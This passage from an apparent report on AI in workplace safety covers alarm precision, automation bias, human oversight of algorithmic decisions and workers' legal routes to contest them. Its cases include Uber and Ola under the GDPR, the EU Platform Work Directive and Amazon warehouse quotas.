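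A simple rule gives the precision at which an alarm deserves a response. Let p be the precision, C the cost of stopping and H the cost of the injury that stopping would avert. Stopping costs C every time. Carrying on costs H when the alarm is correct, which is p × H on average. Stopping is therefore worthwhile if:

p × H > C, or p > C ÷ H

If a stop costs $500 and the injury would cost $50,000, stopping is worthwhile when the chance of injury is above 500 ÷ 50,000, or 1%. It therefore makes sense to stop even if 98 alarms in 100 are false, since the chance of injury is still 2%. This explains why designers accept many false alarms, a tendency that *Employing Eye Trackers to Reduce Nuisance Alarms* finds across many fields.

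The rule assumes that every correct alarm averts an injury, which is rarely true. In the earlier warehouse example, 15% of the forklift system's alarms were correct, meaning that they flagged a dangerous encounter. If one dangerous encounter in 50 would hurt someone, a correct alarm averts $1,000 of harm on average. The threshold for a $500 stop then rises to 50%, far above 15%. Slowing the truck for a moment might cost $5, which lowers the threshold to 0.5%, so the driver should slow down at every alarm but not shut the aisle.

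The same calculation applies to the program that flags dangerous shifts, where one flag in 390 is correct. If a serious injury costs $53,500, as Johnson and colleagues estimate, each flag justifies spending at most about $137 on precautions, less than a day's wages for most American workers.

The person who hears the alarm often faces different costs from the firm. Suppose an excavator operator paid by the load loses $40 by stopping. The alarm protects a labourer on the ground, and an accident would cost the operator perhaps $2,000 in lost work and distress. The operator's threshold for stopping is therefore 40 ÷ 2,000, or 2%, compared with the firm's 1%. If the alarm's precision is 1.5%, stopping is worthwhile for the firm but leaves the operator worse off on average.

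An operator in this position who drives on is responding sensibly to how the job pays. The firm can change that incentive by paying operators for time lost to alarms. Operators would probably take alarms about their own safety more seriously, because they would bear a larger share of the harm. If an injury would cost the operator $20,000, the threshold falls to 0.2%.

Workers also have to estimate the alarm's precision from experience. If the precision is 1.5%, more than one in five workers would find that their first 100 alarms were all false, and could reasonably conclude that the alarm is useless.

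Some alarms are close to useless. Zhou (2026), in *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, tested two vision-language models on 355 pairs of images that differed only in whether a worker stood near an excavator or well clear of it. One model called 74% of the safe scenes hazardous, and the other called all of them hazardous. Both models encoded the distance internally, but their answers depended more on a worker and an excavator appearing together.

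On ordinary site photographs, one of the models flagged 93% of the dangerous scenes and 89% of the safe ones. If 1% of scenes are dangerous, an alarm raises the chance of danger from 1% to 1.04%. Both models are small by 2026 standards, and the best models may do much better, but a buyer can only find out by testing them on safe scenes that contain both a worker and a machine.

### Overruling a system that was right

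Kahn and colleagues also measured the opposite mistake. They showed pictures of aircraft to 236 US Army cadets at West Point and to 702 university-educated people aged 25 or under from nine countries. Participants had a few seconds to classify each aircraft as friendly or enemy. Most then received a recommendation from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer.

When the picture contained enough detail to check the AI's advice, cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than that. This hurt the public's accuracy, since they had classified only 52% of aircraft correctly during practice, barely better than chance.

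Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' training made them better judges of when to rely on AI. Their skill at the task may explain as much, because they scored 77% in practice and needed advice less. The surveys also took place three years apart. Another result is more directly useful to employers. Cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the adviser had undergone extensive testing and 4.6% when testing was still under way, while the public made almost no distinction. People who understand what testing means can apparently use information about it when deciding whether to follow advice.

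Rejecting a system's correct output can be fatal. In 1988 the combat system of the USS Vincennes correctly identified Iran Air Flight 655 as a civilian airliner, according to Kahn and colleagues, but the crew rejected the identification and shot the plane down.

### Inspectors who have the last word

Inspections are a good source of field evidence because agencies often give inspectors a ranking and let them depart from it. The most informative study, *Decision authority and the returns to algorithms* (Kim, Glaeser and colleagues, 2024), evaluated a pilot in an American city's inspection department, though it concerns food hygiene rather than worker safety. An earlier draft, *Decision Authority and the Returns to Algorithms* (Glaeser, Hillis and colleagues, 2022), gives the details.

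For eight weeks in early 2016, the city built each inspector's list from three rankings of restaurants: the inspector's own, one based on the average number of past violations, and one from a machine-learning model that also used Yelp reviews. It shuffled the three together and told inspectors that its data team had added some restaurants, but not that an algorithm had chosen them.

Restaurants that only the inspectors had ranked highly averaged 6.8 violation points, a score that gives serious violations more weight. Restaurants that the algorithms ranked highly averaged about 5 points more, equal to one extra violation of the most serious kind. The simple ranking did about as well as the machine-learning model, though the study was too small to rule out a real difference between them.

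Inspectors visited 58% of the restaurants that appeared only in their own top 20, compared with 27% of those that appeared only in the machine-learning model's and 29% of those from the simple ranking. The most common reason they gave was distance, but an unvisited restaurant chosen by an algorithm was often closer than the one they went to next. They also did not do significantly better at reaching overdue restaurants or finding serious violations.

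They may have been following rules of thumb, such as assuming that older businesses are dirtier. The restaurants they favoured had been open for 7.3 years on average, compared with 1.7 and 3.2 years for the algorithms' choices.

Glaeser and colleagues couldn't tell how clean the unvisited restaurants were, and past violations partly reflect how strict the last inspector was. The inspectors also ranked restaurants in the order they planned to visit them, which may not have matched where they expected the most violations. Still, the inspectors gave up a large gain in prediction for no visible benefit. All 29 departments interviewed for the draft left the final choice to inspectors, and one reported that 39% of its 36 inspectors never used the recommendations.

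The nearest equivalent in labour inspection is the Norwegian trial of machine-generated checklists. The inspectors volunteered, chose the workplaces themselves and could refuse items that the program proposed during a visit. They also made 171 inspections with their ordinary checklists. They found 6.0 violations per visit with the new checklists and 3.7 with the old, but more than half of that gap arose because they used the new ones more often in hotels and restaurants, where violations are common. Within hotels and restaurants, the average was 9.0 with the new checklists and 7.5 with the old, while in construction it was 2.9 with both.

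Here the inspectors mostly welcomed the software. They told Flogard and colleagues that it led them to violations they wouldn't normally have thought of, and 49% of the items it added during visits turned out to be violations. Volunteers may be more open to new tools than their colleagues, and the checklists weren't assigned at random. But the difference may have a more general cause. The restaurant inspectors had time for only 361 of the 1,042 restaurants on their lists, so every algorithm choice they accepted displaced one of their own, while an extra checklist item displaces very little.

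EU-OSHA expects a combination of artificial and human intelligence to be the best way of choosing workplaces to inspect. The restaurant pilot suggests that the combination can be little better than human judgment alone. Dutch labour inspectors have used risk scores to choose among asbestos removal sites since 2024, according to the Dutch Algorithm Register's *IPA risk model* (2024). Adding some sites that inspectors chose themselves to the inspection lists would allow the same comparison for a hazard to workers.

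### Deference that the organisation imposes

Inspectors have more freedom to overrule the software than most supervisors do. A supervisor may accept whatever it proposes because the employer has not given them the time, information or permission to do anything else.

The helmet cameras in the earlier example produced 456 flags a day, of which 240 were false. Reviewing them properly, at two minutes each, would take a supervisor more than 15 hours. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes a similar overload among people who supervise AI agents, software that carries out tasks by itself. They get so many requests for permission that they stop paying attention to what they approve, which researchers call approval fatigue.

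Research on the effect of time pressure is mixed. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) cites one study in which people relied more on automation when rushed and another in which they relied on it less. A rushed supervisor who distrusts the software may dismiss every alert.

Paperwork can also lead supervisors to approve decisions they doubt. Suppose a supervisor thinks there is a 30% chance that an automatic warning letter is wrong. Cancelling it means writing a justification and taking the blame if the worker later gets hurt, while approving it takes one click. If the letter is wrong, the worker bears the consequences. Most supervisors would probably approve the letter, and the record would then show that a human had approved it.

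No field study seems to have measured the effect of requiring reasons for overrides but not for approvals. The closest evidence is a randomised experiment, described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They were less likely to correct wrong labels when doing so took extra effort. Having to spend 20 minutes cancelling a warning letter is a much stronger deterrent than a few extra clicks.

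An employer could remove the bias toward approval by making approving and overriding take equal effort, for example by asking for a one-line reason either way. It could also ask a second person to re-examine a random sample of approvals. Without such a sample, a 98% approval rate could mean either that the software is very good or that reviewers are approving its recommendations without reading them.

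### Does a human reviewer make the system safe?

Many laws and policies assume that software is acceptable if a person has the final say. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examined 41 such policy documents and argued that the assumption is false.

Each of the usual safeguards has weaknesses. A ban on fully automated decisions is easy to satisfy by having someone approve the output without reviewing it. The power to override helps only if people override the right cases, and American judges often used it to jail defendants whom the software recommended releasing. Neither training nor instructions to verify the output reliably removes automation bias. Explanations can make people trust wrong output more. In a later trial with 457 clinicians, described in *From model failure to system harm*, biased AI cut diagnostic accuracy by 11.3 percentage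 points, and image-based explanations did not significantly reduce the loss.

Green concludes that human oversight fails to help and also does harm, because it makes officials feel safe adopting bad tools and shifts blame to front-line staff. If a tool needs frequent overrides, the agency should improve it or stop using it. Before adopting a tool, an agency should have to justify it in writing, with evidence that reviewers can do what the agency expects of them, and win public approval.

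People do catch errors in some settings. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) call the evidence mixed in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* and point to operators who spotted mistakes by automated systems. Green also mentions a child-welfare agency whose staff overrode many of an algorithm's errors.

*Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) lists nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Many of the nine used online workers with no stake in the task. The evidence was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks like those in their own jobs. *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* (2026) examined court cases that a party can win because the other side never responded. Reviewers followed some of the AI's wrong recommendations but caught most of its mistakes, and the gains from its correct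 advice outweighed the losses from its wrong advice.

The reply seems right that expertise and a real stake in the outcome help, although the radiologists were experts too. It offers less comfort about a site supervisor with 456 flags to review. It also leaves out the damage that reviewers do when they change correct decisions. Suppose a reviewer corrects 60% of a system's errors but also overturns 2% of its correct decisions:

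| Per 10,000 decisions | System wrong 5% of the time | System wrong 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Errors before review | 500 | 100 |
| Errors that the reviewer corrects | 300 | 60 |
| Correct decisions that the reviewer overturns | 190 | 198 |
| Errors after review | 390 | 238 |

The same reviewer reduces the worse system's errors but more than doubles the better one's. As software improves, reviewers have to be more selective about overruling it if they are to reduce errors. With a system that is wrong 1% of the time, this reviewer could overturn no more than about 0.6% of correct decisions and still break even.

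The table gives all errors equal weight, but in safety work some do more harm than others. If reviewers can add a precaution but can't cancel one, their mistakes waste time rather than cause injuries. Emergency stops already work this way. The arrangement suits alarms and shutdowns but not disciplinary letters, where the worker needs a reviewer who can cancel the letter.

### What lets a reviewer catch errors

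Sterz and colleagues name four conditions for effective oversight. The reviewer needs the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge of the situation, control over their own actions (including the ability to stay attentive), and the right intentions. A supervisor who sees only a score doesn't know enough about the situation, and one whose bonus depends on clearing the queue may not have the right intentions. The supervisors in the driver-coaching trial, who discussed each clip with the driver, came closer to meeting all four conditions.

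To catch a system's errors, supervisors need evidence that doesn't come from the system itself. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people supervised AI agents at work. They ran tests and inspected the results, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a great deal. Similarly, a supervisor can't catch an error caused by a badly placed camera by replaying its clip, but can by going to look at the scaffold.

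Better displays may not make reviewers more accurate. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a new interface for reviewing an agent's work. People found errors faster and felt more confident with it, but were no more accurate.

In research cited by *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), people relied less on wrong advice when they had to make their own decision before seeing the AI's. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, some participants answered smaller parts of a question without seeing the model's answer. They didn't over-rely on the model in the same way, but where it was right they scored 25 percentage points lower than people who had seen its two best answers. Deciding first also takes time, so an employer might reserve it for decisions that are hard to undo, such as dismissals and permits to enter a confined space.

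*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) treats oversight as a signal detection problem, in which the consequences people expect from an error or from intervening affect how they read the evidence. A supervisor who got into trouble for a needless shutdown will want stronger evidence before ordering another shutdown.

An employer can measure how often its reviewers catch false alerts by planting known errors among the real ones, such as a no-helmet alert for a worker whose hood covers a helmet. If supervisors reject 20 of 50 planted errors, they catch about 40%, give or take 14 percentage points. If that share falls as the number of alerts per shift rises, the employer learns how many alerts one person can review. The planted alerts must never reach a real worker's record, and supervisors should know that the test exists.

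## How workers challenge automated decisions

Employers can plant errors to test how carefully their reviewers work, but the worker concerned is usually best placed to notice a real error. For example, a worker whose hood hid his helmet from the camera knows he was wearing one. Contestation means any way workers learn of, question, reverse or resist a decision about them, from requesting the footage to going on strike.

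To get a warning for not wearing a helmet cancelled, a worker has to find out that software produced it, see the images, and understand that the program treats a helmet as missing whenever it fails to detect one. Then the worker has to reach someone who can cancel the warning and feel safe enough to ask.

A failure at any of these points ends the challenge. Suppose a firm issues 1,000 automatic warnings a year and 100 of them are wrong. Of the 100 workers who receive those, 80% learn that software was involved, 60% of those see the data, 70% of those work out what went wrong, half of those reach someone who can help, and 60% of those dare to pursue the challenge. These percentages are invented, but none is especially pessimistic. The firm then cancels about 10 warnings, so its records suggest an error rate of 1% when the real rate is 10%. If it attached the images to every warning, it would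 cancel about 17.

### Finding out that software decided

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, lets workers ask for a copy of the personal data an employer holds about them. The employer normally has a month to answer. Article 22 bans decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal effects or affect the person about as seriously. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. When an employer relies on a contract or consent, the worker can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. The employer must tell workers that it makes such decisions and give them meaningful information about the logic involved.

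The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* describes how Uber's software suspended the accounts of drivers in France for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and closed accounts permanently if the ratings stayed low. After 171 drivers complained, the case went to the Dutch regulator, which handles Uber's European cases because the company has its European head office in the Netherlands. In August 2026 the regulator fined Uber for making fully automated decisions and for not telling drivers enough about them.

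Uber has appealed the Dutch fine over its automated account suspensions. The company told the Associated Press that the regulator had examined policies Uber dropped years ago, and that it now has human reviews and lets drivers appeal (ABC News, *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts*, 2026). The fraud drivers were suspected of included taking needless detours to raise the fare (Gore-Langton, *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights*, 2026).

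The fine is large enough to make other firms check their own software. It helps the drivers less, because the money goes to the state and they would have to claim compensation separately. The cases date from 2018 to 2022, so a driver whom Uber suspended in 2018 waited eight years for a decision that is still not final.

Article 22 of the GDPR covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. This leaves the gap that Green found in such bans, since a firm can have someone approve decisions without reading them. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice narrowed the gap in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA. It held that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning would seem to cover a safety score that managers almost always follow.

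### The Amsterdam rulings

In three cases decided on 4 April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered what drivers may see and what counts as human involvement. The table draws on summaries of all three cases by WageIndicator, a foundation that collects information on pay and labour law, including its *April 2023* page on drivers whose accounts Uber had closed.

| Case | What the drivers wanted to see | What the company suspected |
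|---|---|---|
| Uber, closed accounts | Data behind the closures | Fraud |
| Uber, British minicab drivers | How software matched them with passengers, set prices and averaged ratings | Fraud or other conduct that might harm Uber, its users or others (six drivers) |
| Ola, a rival ride-hailing firm | Their fraud probability score, their earnings profile and how software shared out trips | Fraud |

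None of the three cases was purely about safety. The accusation against the six British drivers could include dangerous conduct, but the companies were mainly concerned about money. The connection to safety was mostly in the companies' tools. Pitane Blue, a transport news site, described Ola's Guardian system, which checks for unusual departures from a route, and noted that Uber had presented one of its own systems as proof that it put safety first.

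The rulings are still relevant to safety decisions, because whether Article 22 applies depends on how seriously a decision affects the worker, not on the employer's reason for making it. A driver loses the same income whether their account is closed for suspected drowsiness or suspected fraud.

The court rejected Uber's account of its human review, which it found to be largely symbolic, and ruled that trade secrets did not justify withholding the information needed to explain a decision, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). Uber had not spoken personally with the drivers whose accounts it closed. Privacy International's *Dutch court rules Uber and Ola Cabs drivers are employees* adds that the court also rejected the argument that revealing fraud allegations would weaken the platforms' security. (Despite that title, these rulings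 concerned data, not employment status.)

Workers who win in court may still not get an explanation. In October 2023 a lower court found that Uber had still not properly explained its decisions to dismiss two drivers, one from Britain and one from Portugal. *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*, from the drivers' union ADCU, reports that the court ordered Uber to pay that sum, plus €4,000 for each further day. The sum equals 146 days of delay at the daily rate. Worker Info Exchange, a campaign group, brought the case with the union, and the two drivers could hardly have sustained it alone.

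A foundation linked to the same campaign now wants to extend the argument from dismissal to everyday management. In a collective claim, set out in Rechtspraak's *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc*, the foundation argues that Uber breaks Article 22 when software alone sets the pay for a trip and decides which driver gets it. If the claim succeeds, it could matter more for safety than the earlier rulings, because pay and the supply of trips affect how long drivers stay on the road.

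### Reaching someone who can reverse it

Appeals sometimes work. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those, or roughly one in seven of all respondents, were later cleared. These figures may not reflect how often deactivations are wrong overall, because the survey relies on workers' accounts and may have attracted people with a grievance. A worker who normally earns $700 a week and gets the account back after two weeks has still lost $1,400.

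The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 is the most detailed attempt to fix this step. It covers people who find work through apps, such as couriers and taxi drivers, and goes beyond the GDPR in several ways:

- Only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or close an account.
- The platform must give written reasons for such a decision, at the latest on the day it takes effect.
- It must provide a contact person with the authority and training to discuss decisions.
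- When a worker asks for a review, the platform has two weeks to reply, and it must correct a decision that infringed the worker's rights.
- The platform may not process data on workers' emotional or psychological state.

The health and safety rules require platforms to assess whether their automated systems raise the risk of accidents, strain injuries and stress, and to take preventive measures. Platforms may not use the systems in ways that put undue pressure on workers or endanger their health. Few other laws explicitly treat the pace set by software as a safety matter.

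The directive's safety rules protect only people who have an employment relationship, while the right to a human review also covers the genuinely self-employed. A self-employed courier could contest a suspension for late deliveries, but could not use the safety rules to challenge the delivery times that made him ride through red lights. A courier's employment status therefore affects his safety as well as his sick pay. The directive presumes that workers are employees if a platform controls their work, unless the platform proves otherwise. Simet and Bacciarelli cite a European Commission estimate that platforms wrongly class one in five of their workers as independent contractors.

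Four of the 27 member states (Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia) put the directive into national law by the deadline of 2 December 2026, according to Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. About ten others had finished consultations or published plans, and Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had met parts of the directive. Simet and Bacciarelli reported the day before the deadline that eight states, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft law. Unions also warn that some governments plan to weaken existing labour law while doing so, according to Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*.

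A worker generally can't use a directive directly against a private company until a state has written it into national law. So in most of the EU, a suspended courier still depends on the GDPR and existing national law.

### Regulators and warehouse quotas

A regulator can object to how a system measures workers, which helps those who would never file a complaint. In December 2023 the CNIL, France's data protection authority, fined Amazon's French warehouse company €32 million over indicators computed from workers' scanners. One flagged any item scanned less than 1.25 seconds after the previous one. Another recorded interruptions of ten minutes or more, and a third recorded those of one to ten minutes.

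The CNIL objected that such precise measurement could force workers to justify every short break. It also thought it excessive to keep all the data on every worker for 31 days, because Amazon could manage its warehouses with less detailed data. Amazon called the conclusions factually incorrect. The 1.25-second indicator is an awkward case because it might protect workers by flagging haste, but it depends on the same second-by-second record as the measures that discourage rest.

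American states have mostly regulated quotas instead. New York's Warehouse Worker Protection Act, signed in December 2022, requires large warehouse employers to tell workers their quotas and bars quotas that leave no time for meals, rest or the toilet. WorkCompCentral described it more broadly, as a ban on quotas that increase the risk of injury. Workers can also ask for their own speed data and aggregated figures on colleagues doing similar work.

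Workers can use aggregated productivity figures to show that a quota is unrealistic. If the quota is 300 items an hour, a picker who spends ten minutes on a trip to the toilet must work at 360 an hour for the other 50 minutes to meet it. If the figures for the past six months show that only one picker in 20 ever sustains that rate, she has good evidence, beyond her own word, that the quota leaves no time for the break.

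Requiring employers to disclose quotas works poorly when the employer denies having one, as Amazon does. A picker can't know on Monday what speed will keep her out of the slowest 5% that week, because that depends on how fast everyone else works. A quota law may therefore not cover the rule that matters most to her.

New York's 2024 Warehouse Worker Injury Reduction Act requires large operators to hire safety experts to assess injury risks and to implement the experts' recommendations, according to Bloomberg Government's *NY Amazon warehouses at forefront of worker safety legal push* (2025), which also reported an industry challenge in court. The act lets workers demand an assessment of the job itself, whereas the quota law depends on a worker spotting a bad quota.

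Workers at JFK8, an Amazon warehouse on Staten Island with about 6,000 staff, say the company has sidestepped one of the two laws and ignored the other. One of them, Wajdy Bzezi, told Open Society Foundations that he woke up one day in 2024 unable to open his hand, after months of grabbing items from a metal shelf. He was off work for nearly a year and a half and lost two apartments. In October 2026 a coalition of labour and community groups wrote to the state's Department of Labor to demand an investigation, according to the Teamsters' *Coalition Demands New York Department of Labor Investigate Amazon Safety Violations* (2026). The department opened one in early November.

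No findings had been reported by 2 December, so the workers have won an inquiry but not yet a ruling on their complaint. They needed a union, allied organisations and two statutes to get the inquiry, which came nearly four years after the governor signed the first statute. A picker with a sore hand and a printout of her scan rate would probably not have secured an inquiry on her own.

*Not Fired by a Robot* (Gelman, 2026) describes a New Jersey bill that would require an independent assessment and 60 days' notice to workers and their union before an employer introduces a monitoring tool. Workers could see their data and appeal to a trained reviewer with authority to override the system. The bill would also ban quotas likely to contribute significantly to harm. Neither chamber's committee had approved it by late September 2026.

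### The price of complaining

Even a worker with the data and the right to a review may decide not to appeal. Suppose a wrong warning raises the chance of dismissal by 10 percentage points, and losing the job would cost the worker $10,000. Getting the warning cancelled is then worth about $1,000, and an appeal with an even chance of success is worth $500. If there is more than a 5% chance that appealing will get the worker fired, the worker is better off not appealing. Legal rights don't change this calculation much unless workers believe that someone will enforce them quickly.

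Enforcement can be slow, as it has been at Amazon's JFK8 warehouse. Workers there voted for a union in 2022. In April 2026 the National Labor Relations Board, the federal agency that oversees unions, ruled that Amazon had illegally refused to bargain with the union. The ruling also let Amazon challenge the election in court, according to Bloomberg Law's *Amazon Can Contest NYC Union in Court After NLRB Decision* (2026). Amazon had fired one of the local union's vice-presidents in August 2025. Air Freight News reported that a New York state board filed a charge over the firing and that Amazon sued the state, arguing that only the federal board could handle such cases.

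The charge is an allegation, and the employer may have had other grounds for the firing. But the firing may discourage colleagues from disputing idle-time warnings even before a court rules on the charge.

### Bargaining over the rule

Unions can try to change the rule behind thousands of automated decisions, whereas an appeal can at best correct one. Workers also don't have to complain alone when a union acts for them.

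The Teamsters' 2023 contract with UPS restricts the company's use of cameras that face the driver. This protects every driver's privacy at once, but it may make driving less safe. In the trial by Bell and colleagues described earlier, coaching with clips from in-cab cameras roughly halved the odds of a serious event. A contract could instead allow clips for coaching and forbid their use in discipline. Drivers would then have to trust the company to follow that rule, and a union with little trust in management may reasonably prefer no clips at all.

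In late 2024, over 1,500 warehouse workers at the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths struck for 17 days. They wanted better pay and objected to a framework that measured each worker's speed against computed standards. Shelves emptied, and Woolworths put its lost sales at about A$140 million. No individual appeal could put that kind of pressure on an employer, but the strikers lost more than two weeks' wages. Unions have since gained a less costly option in New South Wales, where a new law lets them inspect such software.

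In Germany, an employer must get the agreement of the works council, which employees elect to represent them within the firm, before introducing technology that can monitor workers' behaviour or performance. If they can't agree, a conciliation board decides. Since 2021, a council that has to assess AI can also bring in an expert at the employer's expense. The expert can help the council understand the rule a system applies, which most individual workers and probably most safety representatives can't do alone.

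In *Worker participation and representation*, a report for EU-OSHA, Molina, Caprile and colleagues (2024) reviewed 34 documents and a handful of cases. At a Swedish mining company and a Danish manufacturer, involving workers' representatives in designing the systems helped prevent several kinds of risk. Two small rider-run delivery cooperatives in Spain kept their algorithms under human supervision and added safeguards for riders.

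The evidence is encouraging but weak. Molina and colleagues assembled the cases from documents and, for one, an interview with a researcher. They did not compare these firms with similar ones that left workers out, and they focused on stress and workload instead of injuries. Firms that invite workers to help design software probably treat them better in other ways too. In the cooperatives, the effects of participation can't be separated from those of ownership, since the people who set the delivery times also have to meet them as riders.

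Molina and colleagues also found that negotiated solutions are much less likely where unions are weak, and that representatives struggle to deal with software because it is opaque and keeps changing. A committee that approves a camera system may not know about a later update that adds a score, so an agreement should cover changes to the system as well as its purchase. Only 35% of digitalised European workplaces consult staff about safety effects at all.

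### Refusing and working around

Workers who can't change a decision may refuse to follow it. The right to refuse dangerous work legally protects some of them, but software can penalise a refusal without anyone intending it. Simet and Bacciarelli report that platform drivers in a dozen countries told Human Rights Watch they took rides they considered unsafe. The drivers feared that refusing would hurt their ratings and that they might lose their accounts. The data look the same whether a driver declines a ride because the passenger looks violent or because the fare is low.

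The delivery company Deliveroo used a system that gave riders less access to shifts if they had missed work, even when they had been sick or on strike. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled this unlawful. The rule was also a safety problem because it rewarded riders who worked while sick. A simple fix could be to let riders give a reason for an absence or a refused job, leave those cases out of their score, and have a person check a sample for abuse.

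Workarounds are less visible than refusals. *AI Is Turbocharging Bosses' Efforts to Spy on Their Workers* (Arria, 2026) describes a 2015 investigation that found UPS workers speeding, driving with bulkhead doors open and misdelivering parcels to meet monitored quotas. Like machine operators who disable guards, they broke rules to meet the demands of the job. Such workarounds can endanger other people, such as pedestrians crossing in front of the van. Workers also lose evidence that would support a complaint, because the records show that they met the quota.

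Employers tend to treat workarounds as misconduct, but how common a workaround is can show whether the rule is at fault. If 3 of 200 pickers skip the ladder, a supervisor should talk to the three. If 120 do, the expected speed almost certainly leaves too little time to use the ladder, and warning them all would only teach them to hide the shortcut better. Employers can learn how common a workaround is by asking for anonymous reports of skipped steps and promising not to use them in discipline, though workers will believe the promise only if the employer has kept earlier ones.

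### What employers say against openness

Employers have three main objections to explaining their systems and letting workers contest them, and each has some force.

Companies argue that the details are trade secrets. The Amsterdam court gave this argument little weight, and in February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice set a more careful rule in another credit-scoring case. A company must explain, in terms the person can understand, which data it used and how they led to the result, but it does not have to hand over the algorithm. If it says that even this explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the information to a court or regulator, which weighs the person's interest against the company's. For most workplace systems the rule is easy to apply. The man in the hood needs the image and the rule that three readings in a row trigger an alert, and neither would help a competitor much.

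Employers also worry that workers will game a rule once they know it. The strength of this objection depends on what the software measures. If it measures the hazard itself, such as a truck's speed or a person's distance from a crane, workers can only game the rule by driving slower or standing further away, which is what the employer wants, so publishing the limit can only help. The objection is stronger for indirect signs of danger, like hard braking, since drivers can learn to brake softly and go on using their phones. It is strongest for fraud detection, where the people who study the rule most closely may be the fraudsters. An employer who fears gaming should perhaps ask whether the measure is good enough to justify punishing anyone. The employer could also publish what it measures but keep the exact trigger secret, or show each worker the evidence after the event.

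The last objection is that an appeal could delay urgent action. If a camera shows a driver falling asleep at the wheel, the employer can take him off the road at once, without waiting two weeks for a reviewer to consider his appeal. Decisions about his record, pay and job are rarely urgent, so the employer can make them later.

The dispute is then about whether drivers are paid during the review. Suppose a firm suspends 100 drivers a year on safety grounds, half of them wrongly, for ten working days each, and a day's pay is €120. If the suspensions are unpaid, the 50 wrongly suspended drivers lose €60,000 in total, and the firm has little reason to hurry. If the firm pays all 100, it spends €120,000, and cutting the review to two days would save it €96,000, which would pay for many hours of reviewers' time. Paid suspension also means paying drivers who were dangerous, which some managers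 will find hard to accept, but it lets the firm stop a driver on fairly weak evidence without punishing him.

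## Who answers for harm

Unlike a mistaken warning letter, an injury can't be reversed on appeal. After an accident, someone has to compensate the worker, and someone has to make sure it doesn't happen again. Working out who is responsible for each is harder when several firms built and ran the system that made the decision.

### One collision, five explanations

Suppose a warehouse fits its forklifts with the AI braking described earlier, which misses about 1 person in 100 overall but half of those who are kneeling. Trusting the system, the warehouse raises the speed limit in its aisles from 2 to 3 metres per second. An agency worker kneels behind a stack of pallets to cut a strap. A forklift comes round the stack 5 metres away, the system doesn't detect him, and the forklift hits him and breaks his leg.

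| | Could have known | Controlled | Explanation afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | Its tests showed poor detection of kneeling people | Training data, contents of the manual | The manual describes the system as an aid to the driver |
| Integrator, which installed it | A higher detection threshold means more missed people | Threshold, camera position | The warehouse wanted fewer needless stops |
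| Employer | People kneel in that aisle every shift | Speed limit, layout, choice of system | It bought an approved product and trained its drivers |
| Shift manager | Drivers had reported two near misses | Who works where, whether the aisle stays open | Only the integrator can change the settings |
| Driver | Pallets hid part of the aisle | Steering, brakes, speed below the limit | The truck had always stopped for people before |

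Each explanation is partly true, but the parties did not have equal control. At the new limit, a truck needs 6.75 metres to stop, including the distance it travels while the driver reacts, so even an attentive driver would have hit the man at about 2.6 metres per second. At the old limit, the same driver would have stopped in 4 metres, a metre short of him.

The new speed limit was therefore safe only if the network detected everybody. Keeping the old limit would have added only about 22 minutes of driving a day in total, assuming the trucks make 200 trips a day along a 40-metre aisle at 2 metres per second instead of 3.

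### Why the employer keeps the duty

Safety law in most countries places responsibility first on the employer, whatever tool it uses. Safe Work Australia, which develops Australia's model safety laws, says that a duty holder cannot transfer its duty to anyone else and that a contract term that tries to do so is invalid. Under its AI guidance, which the law firm Thomsons says came out on 23 July 2026, the ordinary process for managing hazards also applies to AI.

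The employer is usually the only party that can put the facts together. For example, a vendor might know that its camera network misses kneeling people, while only the shift manager, who hasn't been told about that flaw, knows that workers kneel in a particular aisle. The employer can ask both of them. It can also install a barrier, which would protect the workers whether or not the network detected them. If buying the software moved the duty to the vendor, a firm could escape responsibility by choosing a camera over a barrier.

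According to Safe Work Australia, the Australian model laws require designers of AI to make their products as safe as is reasonably practicable and to tell the businesses that use them about the hazards they have identified. Several parties, including the employer, can owe a duty over the same risk, and each must meet its own in full. They can still divide the work. *Primary duty of care*, from the South Australian regulator SafeWork SA, gives the example of a building site where one contractor may provide the washing and rest facilities as long as the other checks that they are adequate.

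Employers must usually do whatever is "reasonably practicable", which means weighing the likelihood and severity of harm against the cost of preventing it. A firm that could have avoided the collision for 22 minutes of driving a day would struggle to defend itself. The law firm HSF Kramer asks whether employers might also one day have to adopt AI to meet their duties. In principle it seems they might, since a cheap and reliable detector would be a reasonable precaution, but few of the detectors described so far have evidence that would support such a requirement.

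### Contractors, secrecy and proof

The simple picture of one employer with one duty breaks down in three places, and the collision involves all of them.

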